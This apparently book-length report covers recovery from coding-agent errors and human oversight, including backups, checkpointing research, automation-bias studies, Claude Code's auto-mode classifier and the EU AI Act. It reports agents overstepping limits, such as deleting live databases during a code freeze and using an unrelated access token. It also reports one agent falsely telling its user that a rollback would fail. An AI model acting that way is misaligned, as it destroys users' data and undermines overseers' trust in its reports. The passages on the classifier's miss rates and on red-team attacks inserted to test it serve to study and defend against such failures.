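The best-known deletions by coding agents are poor examples of late discovery. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing. According to SaaStr's own account, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent deleted the live database without Lemkin's approval. The database held 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles.

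Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work. Vanlightly, in an essay on what happens after AI errors, writes that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got the data back. The AI Incident Database records that the agent's false claim delayed the recovery.

SaaStr's explanation is that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks. It could still answer confidently about them. A user who accepted that answer would have made a commission error, like the pilots who shut down a working engine, and would have made a recoverable loss permanent. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known what he learned later.

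Replit's rollback reverts the whole development environment, including later edits and database changes, according to the company's description quoted by The Stack. Prompt discovery mattered here because if Lemkin had kept working for a week before noticing, the same rollback would have erased that week's work.

Replit responded by separating development databases from those used by customers. It also added a one-click restore and gave the agent access to the documentation.

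### DataTalks.Club and the hidden snapshot

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code delete some cloud resources that he thought were duplicates. His post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), describes what he saw and why he didn't intervene.

Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and lists what it manages in a state file. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform acted as though nothing existed and began creating everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and asked it to remove only the duplicates.

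While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, and he didn't notice. It then proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command, arguing that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this "looked logical" and let it run. But the state file now listed the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, his course platform, so the command deleted that too, along with two and a half years of students' submissions.

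Grigorev supervised quite actively and caught the first problem. He accepted the second because the explanation would have been correct for the state file he had in mind. Rereading the command wouldn't have revealed the mistake, but reading the list of resources it was about to destroy probably would have.

He discovered the loss soon afterwards, when he checked the platform and found it offline. The automatic backups were gone too. He paid for faster support from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. About a day after the deletion, AWS restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

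### PocketOS and the backups that seemed lost

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing. The agent decided to fix a problem with a login credential by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database.

The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. Nobody had approved it. The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request directly to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

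Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the backups seemed to be gone as well. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

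PocketOS restored its database from a January copy, so customers who had joined in the three months since then were missing from it. Stripe, the payment company, was still billing them, and PocketOS couldn't return Stripe's records to their January state.

Some backups had survived, however. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data about two days after the deletion, within 30 minutes of its chief executive and Crane getting in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as apparently restored in full.

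Restoring the data couldn't reverse the harm done on Saturday. The rental companies had already done a day of emergency work, and some of their customers had presumably waited at the counter.

### What these cases can and can't show

In all three cases, the first evidence wrongly suggested that the data was permanently lost. The agent told Lemkin so, Grigorev saw an empty list of snapshots, and Crane saw no recent backups. This is a good reason to ask the hosting company before giving up, and to avoid overwriting anything in the meantime.

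Customers can't count on a provider to recover deleted data. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer asked for help with a deleted volume in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), and an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. In a thread about an accidentally deleted database schema, another customer was told that nothing could be done without backups that the customer had set up. The customer then cited Railway's disaster backups, which the company had by then described in public. A company that keeps backups for disasters such as a data centre fire may not offer them to every customer who deletes something by mistake.

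Delay caused little of the harm in these incidents. SaaStr's database, the DataTalks.Club platform and PocketOS were all in active use, so their owners noticed the damage quickly. Faster detection wouldn't have prevented PocketOS's disruption that Saturday, because Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes.

Incidents like these are also more likely to become news than silent errors, because a database that vanishes in nine seconds makes a good story, whereas a shop that loses some ski customers may never realise that an agent was responsible. The published cases are therefore very weak evidence of how often people discover a mistake after the recovery window has closed. Stronger reasons to worry about late discovery are the long delays in other incidents, such as the false police tip, and the fact that many backups expire within weeks.

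### Soft deletion

Soft deletion hides data from the user at first and erases it later, which creates a recovery window. The recycle bin on a computer works this way. Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, also worked this way and waited 48 hours before erasing a volume.

The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request through Railway's programming interface, which erased volumes immediately. The same deletion made through the dashboard could have been undone for 48 hours. Railway has since extended that delay to the programming interface.

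The investor Nick Davidov let Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork remove temporary Office files. According to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic's Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*, the agent deleted a folder of family photographs using text commands that bypassed the Trash. Apple's online storage had already copied the deletion, and Davidov had no separate backup. He recovered the photographs because Apple keeps deleted files for 30 days.

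Designers often build undo into the buttons that people click. Agents tend to use text commands and programming interfaces, where a deletion may take effect at once. A user who has often recovered files from the Trash may therefore expect a protection that the agent's tools don't provide.

Davidov's case also shows how easily discovery could come too late. People can go months without opening a folder of old photographs. If he had first looked for his at a birthday two months later, Apple's 30-day recovery period would have ended.

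By the same reasoning, Railway's 48-hour window would help a company whose website goes down, but not the sports shop. If mistakes take 60 days on average to surface, a two-day window leaves time to repair only 3% of them. Longer windows require more storage, and they can conflict with a customer's wish to have data erased promptly.

### Backups that the agent can't reach

A backup is much less useful if the same action can destroy both it and the original. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. He recovered them from Dropbox, which kept earlier versions that the agent couldn't change or delete.

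Cross also describes an unverified report from September 2026, in which an agent deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. The project's Git history, a record of earlier versions of the files, could have restored much of the work, but it was stored on the same computer and the agent wiped it too.

After his own incident, Grigorev set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage and turned on settings that block deletion until someone disables them. He also automated a nightly test that builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. This test would probably reveal an empty or unreadable backup, but not a silent error. A backup of the shop's database made after 1 September would pass, even with 1,200 customers missing.

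An untested backup can turn out not to exist. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season a few weeks before its release, and the backup system had failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the raw footage survived, so the producers had to edit the whole season again. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor" rather than AI. Both could have contributed, since the agent reportedly deleted the edit, but somebody had given it access to the server and somebody was responsible for the backups.

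### What checkpoints can restore

A checkpoint is a saved state that an agent or its user can return to during a task. Zhuang and colleagues' system, AgentRewind, saves one each time the language model makes a decision. Each checkpoint records the files in the agent's working folder and the agent's context, which is the text of the task so far.

When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files and the context to that point, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

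The researchers tested this on 82 engineering assignments, each with five to 12 requirements. Agents using GPT-5.4 completed 62% of the assignments without AgentRewind and 88% with it. The researchers also took 50 attempts that had got stuck and had agents continue each one both with and without rewinding. Agents finished 30% of them by rewinding and 8% by carrying on from where they were. The mistakes in these attempts were evidently hard to repair even with good checkpoints.

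One assignment shows why an exact copy matters. The agent had to repair a program that reads astronomical images and then catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately faulty so that engineers could test whether the program rejected them, and the agent was supposed to leave them unchanged. It used the wrong setting and overwrote all six with valid images.

An agent without checkpoints made six new faulty files. The program rejected them as it should, but their contents didn't match the originals, so the assignment failed. Another agent restarted from the beginning after each failure. This restored the original files but discarded the finished repairs, and after 26 restarts the agent still hadn't met every requirement. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the mistake, kept its repairs and completed the assignment.

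Restoring only part of the situation can be worse than restoring nothing. When the researchers rewound the agent's context but did not restore its files, the success rate was 44%, compared with 62% for agents that never rewound. The agent may have been mistaken about the state of its files. The success rate was also low, at 51%, when AgentRewind restored everything but left out the note about the failed attempt, which made it easier for the agent to repeat the mistake.

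Wang and colleagues found a similar limit in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. They judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. These figures depend on a language model's classification of every run.

### What checkpoints can't restore

AgentRewind's checkpoints cover only the files in the agent's working folder. They can't reverse a network request, a message or a change in an outside service. AgentRewind could restore the sports shop's customer list if it was a file in that folder. But most shops probably keep their lists in an online database, where AgentRewind couldn't restore them even a minute later.

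The system also needs a signal that the work has gone wrong. In the tests, an automatic checker reported the first requirement the agent had failed to meet. After a silent error like the one in the shop, nothing would have prompted the agent to rewind.

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can cause new mistakes if the agent has already acted on the outside world. Suppose an agent pays a £300 invoice, hits an error and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. The money has gone, but the restored context contains no record of the payment, so the agent may pay again. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that agents restored by current systems can repeat payments.

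Ordinary payment software prevents duplicates by attaching a unique key to each request, so the bank can recognise and ignore a repeat. This works less reliably with agents, because a language model writes the request afresh each time. If the software derives the key from the wording, a slightly different request gets a different key. AgentRewind avoids part of the problem by reading the steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of repeating them. For a payment made after the checkpoint, the agent's note would have to record that the money had already been sent.

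A safer system would keep a list of outside actions that survives any rollback, and would plan how to compensate for each one. The plan might be to request a refund for a payment or send a correction after a wrong email. Nothing can adequately compensate for a message that reveals a secret, so the system should stop it before the agent sends it.

Public descriptions of agents seldom cover repair in detail. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources, and found that 40 clearly describe how agents use tools but only two clearly describe recovery. Some developers may have recovery systems that they haven't described. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and calls rollback the rarest capability.

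With agents of that kind, what the agent has stored may also need repair. Suppose the shop's agent has stored its six-month rule for inactive customers. The owner finds a forgotten backup and restores all 1,200 records, but nobody corrects the rule. At the next clean-up, the agent deletes the ski customers again.

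## Measures that help people catch more mistakes

Rollback helps only after someone has noticed a mistake. Varying the look of a dialog can slow habituation, and a redesigned action trace may speed up a review, but neither reduces the number of decisions the reviewer has to make. Other measures are meant to make people better reviewers, or to change which decisions they face and when.

### Seeing the machine fail during training

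People who have only seen a machine succeed tend to trust it too much. If it fails while they are practising, they may check it more carefully afterwards.

The second life-support experiment partly tested this idea. All the students were warned that the computer could be wrong, but half also encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports that 4.5% of those students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.4% of the others.

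The early failure led students to check more for the rest of the session. Among students who worked with the computer for two hours, those who had seen it fail opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify its correct diagnoses, while the others opened 92.0%. The gap didn't noticeably shrink, even though the computer was right 20 times in a row. Still, two hours is short compared with the months that someone may use an agent.

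Practice with one kind of failure doesn't seem to prepare people for another. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports on 23 engineering students who used a similar simulation. During practice, the computer failed to announce two of ten faults for some students and announced all ten for the rest. In the test, 80% of the students who had seen every fault announced missed the first unannounced one, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed announcements. But when the computer later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

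Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. Students who had received wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when no alarm was showing. Similarly, a user who has seen an agent delete the wrong file might start reading deletion prompts carefully but still not check the emails the agent sends.

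Students whose practice had included no faults had nearly caught up by the second unannounced fault of the test. They missed it 22% of the time, compared with 18% for students who had practiced with faults. These percentages are rough because there were so few students, but people seem to have learned about as much from one real failure as from practicing with faults. A failure during practice, however, does no harm, and the trainer can point it out.

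Explaining errors to people takes less time than staging failures. Skitka tested this approach on the 144 students who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the computer's instructions and others that they must. The rest also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Students followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions if they had learned that they could verify, 3.31 if they had learned that they must, and 2.59 if they had learned about the errors. The difference between the first two averages could be due to chance. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference, and none of the training reduced omission errors.

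These gains seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Much of the disagreement is about the word "prevent". Students who had learned about the errors still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, but the training reduced these mistakes by about a third, which is worthwhile if the training is cheap. The review's conclusion fits instructions to verify, which had no measurable effect. Concluding that all training is useless would be too pessimistic, especially for training in which people experience failures.

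The owner of the sports shop could practise on a copy of the customer database, with an agent set up to misread some requests. But somebody would have to build the exercise, and it would need to include several kinds of mistake.

### Making people answer for their decisions

People who expect to justify a decision have more reason to look at the evidence first. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared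 among those held accountable.

The evidence from professional pilots is weaker. Mosier and colleagues also varied accountability in their flight experiment and found no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

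Accountability is most promising where a reviewer would otherwise bear little of the loss. An employee who will have to explain a bad approval has a reason to spend 20 seconds reading the prompt, even if the damage would fall on the employer. But accountability doesn't help when the prompt leaves out information the reviewer needs. The sports shop's owner would have borne the whole loss but still approved the deletion, because nothing in the prompt suggested that it involved skis. Accountable employees may also waste time by refusing harmless actions to protect themselves.

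### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. In one version, people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, so the AI's answer can't influence their first judgement.

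Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Depending on the design, they had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the suggestions did.

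People with a high need for cognition, the psychological term for enjoying effortful thought, benefited more than others from these designs. Those who most need a push to think may gain the least from it. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) also points out that users gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that wants people to keep using its agent therefore has a reason not to adopt those designs.

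Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs, meant to make people pause, failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. It also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Making checks easier may therefore matter as much as making people pause.

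The successful experiments tested separate decisions rather than a long stream of similar dialogs. A user who had to answer a question before each of 80 prompts would probably start typing anything to dismiss it. The method seems better suited to a few large actions. Before showing its list, the sports shop's agent could have asked the owner roughly how many customers they expected to delete. If the owner had written "about 300" and then seen a list of 1,200, they would have had good reason to stop.

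### Planting errors on purpose

Airport X-ray machines can occasionally add the image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag. The screener then learns that the image was a test and whether they caught it. With these planted images, screeners see weapons more often and get feedback on their misses, which ordinary work seldom provides. Employers can also measure how many each screener catches.

An agent could give its user test prompts in the same way. The swapped prompt in Anthropic's study of paid testers shows that this can be safe. However, the study measured how people reviewed prompts, not whether planted errors made them better at it.

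If planted errors make people expect more mistakes, they will object more readily, which isn't always an improvement. In the earlier signal detection example, a miss was 100 times as bad as a false alarm for the reviewer. When one action in 1,000 is bad, that reviewer does best by catching only 44% of the bad actions.

Suppose planted errors lead the reviewer to act as though one action in 100 were bad. The reviewer then catches 84% of the real mistakes, or about four more per 10,000 actions, but also objects to about 1,430 more good actions. Given the harm assumed for each kind of error, the extra objections do more than three times as much harm as the extra catches prevent. Planted errors should therefore help mainly people who object too rarely or who have stopped reading. Those who have stopped reading may start taking in information again, which would improve their sensitivity as well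 as their criterion.

Search experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that the planted errors also need to resemble real ones. A user who has learned to refuse commands that wipe a whole disk may still approve a plausible request to delete inactive customers' records.

### Asking about plans and costly actions

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. If a task has 40 steps, spending 20 seconds on each prompt takes more than 13 minutes, while reading the plan carefully might take three. The plan can also reveal the agent's assumptions, as it might have in the sports shop.

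Approving a plan can give the agent more freedom than the user notices. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, one option in Claude Code approves the plan and starts auto mode, while another makes the user approve each edit. The user can also ask for changes or edit the plan's text. Pressing Shift+Tab normally leaves planning mode, but it approves the plan while the approval dialog is open, so a user who presses it out of habit could approve a plan by accident.

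Showing prompts only for actions that could do serious damage also reduces the number of decisions. Shi and DiFranzo recommend asking for the user's attention before an action that is consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when other people are affected. A dialog that appears after the agent has sent a payment is too late. Only six of the 63 public sources they examined made clear where such checkpoints occur.

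Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten are mistakes. If it shows a prompt for every action, one prompt in 1,000 concerns a mistake, and reading them all takes about 55 hours at 20 seconds each. If it shows prompts only for the 100 riskiest actions, and these include eight of the ten mistakes, reading takes 33 minutes and one prompt in 12 or 13 concerns a mistake. For a careful reader who catches 80% of the mistakes shown, reading is then worthwhile if a mistake would lose the user more than about five minutes, compared with seven hours when every action has a prompt. The user also has a reason to take each prompt seriously, as people do with browser warnings about malware. But the other two mistakes go ahead without a prompt.

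Some professional users already divide their attention this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article Anthropic published about its customers, describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but approves the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at another company set auto mode not to approve emails and chat messages. A third customer checks every action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. These customers chose to appear in a favourable article, so their examples don't show how common these habits are.

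Someone still has to decide in advance which actions are risky. The deletion in the sports shop could have been classed as reversible because a backup existed, although only for 30 days. PocketOS's founder didn't know that the access token in an unrelated file could delete a database, so a system that relies on the user's description of what each tool can do wouldn't have flagged that risk either.

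### Adding a second reviewer

If two people each catch 60% of an agent's mistakes, and whether one catches a mistake is independent of whether the other does, together they catch 84%. The second person adds nothing if both miss the same mistakes. Each may also check less because they expect the other to catch problems. If that lowers each person's catch rate to 37%, the pair catches only about 60%, the same as one person who feels fully responsible. In Skitka's experiment, pairs made about as many errors as people working alone.

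A second reviewer is more useful if they have different information from the first. The master of the *Royal Majesty* gained little from repeated checks that all relied on the same GPS unit. Likewise, a colleague who reads the same prompt about 1,200 inactive customers may know no more than the owner, but a colleague who looks up three regular ski customers in the order history would find the problem.

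Shi and DiFranzo warn that an agent may write both the explanation and the check used to justify its own work. Only four of their 63 sources gave clear information about whether the checking was independent. One solution is to have a separate AI model check the work, provided it doesn't simply accept the first agent's account.

Adding a second human reviewer roughly doubles the time spent on review and requires two people to be available, so it makes more sense for making a large payment or deleting a customer list than for editing a draft.

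### Waiting before an action takes effect

A holding period delays an action so that somebody can still cancel it. A delay of a few seconds can let people take back hasty clicks, as participants did in Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment.

A longer hold can help people catch mistakes, but only if they use the time to check. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others in which one computer aid carried out its repairs automatically unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed time. Operators spent longer checking this aid's diagnoses than those of an aid that left the repairs to them. They also did better when the automation later failed completely. But time pressure differed between the aids and people improved with practice, so the experiment isn't strong evidence that a veto period makes people more careful.

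If people discover mistakes at a constant rate, the formula for the recovery window also applies to a hold. A one-day hold would catch 63% of mistakes that take an average of one day to discover, but less than 2% of those that take an average of 60 days. For the sports shop, the length of the hold would matter much less than whether something prompted the owner to check the list before the hold ended.

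Holding periods suit actions that rollback can't reverse, such as emails and payments. They work less well when the next step depends on the result. If an agent must book a hotel before it can arrange the airport transfer, holding the booking until tomorrow delays everything that follows. A user who doesn't cancel is also taken to have agreed, even if they were too busy to review the action.

### How automated approval works

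Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example of automated approval. According to Anthropic's guide, recent versions use it by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, whatever the user's subscription.

Auto mode first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. It ignores very broad permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python program, because they might let the most dangerous commands skip review. It then allows most actions that only read information and most edits to files in the project folder, which the user can usually inspect afterwards. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a second AI model, called a classifier, for review.

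By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems, the transfer of sensitive data to outsiders and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It also blocks Terraform's "destroy" command, which deleted the DataTalks.Club platform.

A user can permit many of these actions by asking for them specifically. For example, "you can force-push" permits overwriting shared history only if the user also names the project branch to overwrite. Permission normally covers one action, so the classifier should block the next one.

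According to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, the classifier works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reasons about the action at more length and may clear it. In Anthropic's tests, the quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

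In signal detection terms, the longer reasoning raised sensitivity from about 2.9 to 3.6 and moved the criterion from about −0.1 to 0.8. The full system is better at telling good actions from bad ones, but it needs more evidence before it blocks an action. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers to get far fewer interruptions.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval, and removes the contents of files and web pages because they might contain an attacker's instructions. This makes the review more independent, but it also hides useful facts. If an agent proposes to cancel a computing job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

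When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. The user sees a notification and can permit the action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

### The case for automated approval

A classifier can review commands throughout a session without getting bored. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same. A classifier can also check details that a hurried person might skip. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because the role didn't match the request.

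Outside testing helped improve auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic about some that succeeded. Anthropic changed the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This suggests that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had been given, though artificial attacks may differ from an agent's ordinary mistakes.

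A test by another company, Trajectory Labs, provides only limited evidence of how much auto mode helps. The company made 720 attempts to mislead three recent Claude models with hidden instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. But without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves provided most of the protection. The attempts also covered just 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times.

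Gusto, a payroll software company, found that about 10% of its sessions contained an action that auto mode had blocked. Anthropic treats this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could explain the figure. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, a session with 25 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block.

### Missed actions and misplaced trust

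In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite shared history. Another person could make the same mistake, but the user who wrote the request knows what they meant.

This matters for a vague word like "inactive". Auto mode might have stopped the sports shop's agent, because the six-month rule was the agent's own guess and the deletion affected records the agent hadn't created. Or it might have treated the owner's request as permission. Either way, the classifier would have had no information that many of the customers buy skis every winter. The classifier and the agent are also both Claude models by default, so they could misread a word in the same way.

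Auto mode gives the user fewer chances to supply that knowledge because, according to Anthropic's guide, it encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. The guide also warns that the classifier can lose an instruction such as "don't push", because the software may shorten a long conversation and drop the message. A user who needs a guarantee has to write a permanent rule that blocks the action.

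Better protection could also lead users to take more risks. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, while auto mode missed 11%. At those rates, a user who switches to auto mode is worse off only if the agent attempts nearly eight times as many dangerous actions. But someone who already catches 90% by reading carefully would gain almost nothing from switching, and even a small increase in risky work could leave them worse off.

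Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default. One engineer often runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. Another customer says employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. Customers wanted this benefit, and it may be reasonable for work they can inspect later. But this way of working also resembles the conditions that produced complacency in the 1993 flight experiment, where the automation performed consistently and people had other tasks to do.

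Users may come to assume that every action auto mode allows is safe, in which case nobody is looking for the mistakes its classifier misses. The few prompts users still get could be easier to notice than the eightieth prompt of the day, but users may have to judge them after hours away from the work. None of Anthropic's published tests measured whether people review results less carefully after switching to auto mode.

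### Matching measures to causes

Users can combine several of these measures because they address different parts of the problem. A small business could use software to review routine actions, while a person approves deletions and outgoing messages and looks up a few familiar records before each large change.

| Measure | Cause it mainly addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experiencing failures in training | Too much trust in a reliable machine | Carries over poorly to other kinds of failure |
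| Accountability | Too little reason to make an effort | Adds no information |
| Deciding first | Accepting the machine's answer without thinking | Users dislike it, and results are mixed |
| Planted errors | Rare mistakes and little feedback | Helps mostly with similar errors |
| Plan approval | Too many small decisions | Misses errors made while carrying out the plan |
| Prompts only for costly actions | Habituation and the time that reading takes | Misses dangers that look routine |
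| Independent second reviewer | Gaps in one person's knowledge | Takes time, and both may share a blind spot |
| Holding period | Hasty clicks | Ends before slow discoveries |
| Automated approval | Habituation and tiredness | Can misread permission and invite too much trust |

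## Human oversight in law, and who is held responsible

The owner of the sports shop can adopt or ignore any of these measures, but EU law will require human oversight for some kinds of AI system. The law also names automation bias as a problem.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the article on human oversight, covers only the systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

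- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the bodies most likely to use such systems.

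The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Article 14 is addressed to providers, while Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this division doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The provider of a radiology tool can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides whether a radiologist has two minutes or ten for each scan. The clause on automation bias covers only the provider's duties, though Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can plausibly be read as giving deployers a similar duty.

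### When it applies, and to which agents

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

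Most everyday agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. The listed high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that edits code, books a holiday or tidies a shop's customer list normally isn't meant for any of these uses. The 2026 regulation also clarifies that a system meant only for automation or convenience doesn't count as a safety component. But classification depends on purpose, so an agent sold to rank job applicants could be high-risk even if it runs on the same language model as the shop's agent.

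A provider can also decide that its system is exempt because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it only supports a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to a system that is only meant to support them. Having a human reviewer could therefore help exempt a system from the rule meant to make that reviewer effective.

People who use an agent for private purposes aren't deployers. The shop's owner is a deployer, but has no duties under Article 26 because the agent isn't high-risk. The owner has a general duty to support the AI literacy of any staff who use it. The 2026 regulation softened this from a duty to ensure that staff were sufficiently literate.

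### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that such policies rely on oversight that people can't reliably provide. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

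An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee rubber-stamp them. Giving the employee real discretion may not help much either, because people often override an algorithm in the wrong cases. US judges have frequently detained defendants whom a risk-scoring tool recommended releasing, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. People also accept bad advice, as when police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

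Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems seem acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so if it made no difference, there was no reason to use it.

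A simple calculation shows how an oversight rule could do harm even if the overseers catch some mistakes. If they catch a share r of them, total harm still rises when the rule leads people to use the system more than

1 / (1 − r)

times as much. If overseers catch 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, a 16% increase in use cancels the benefit. If they catch 60%, use would have to increase two and a half times. The extra use may of course bring benefits too.

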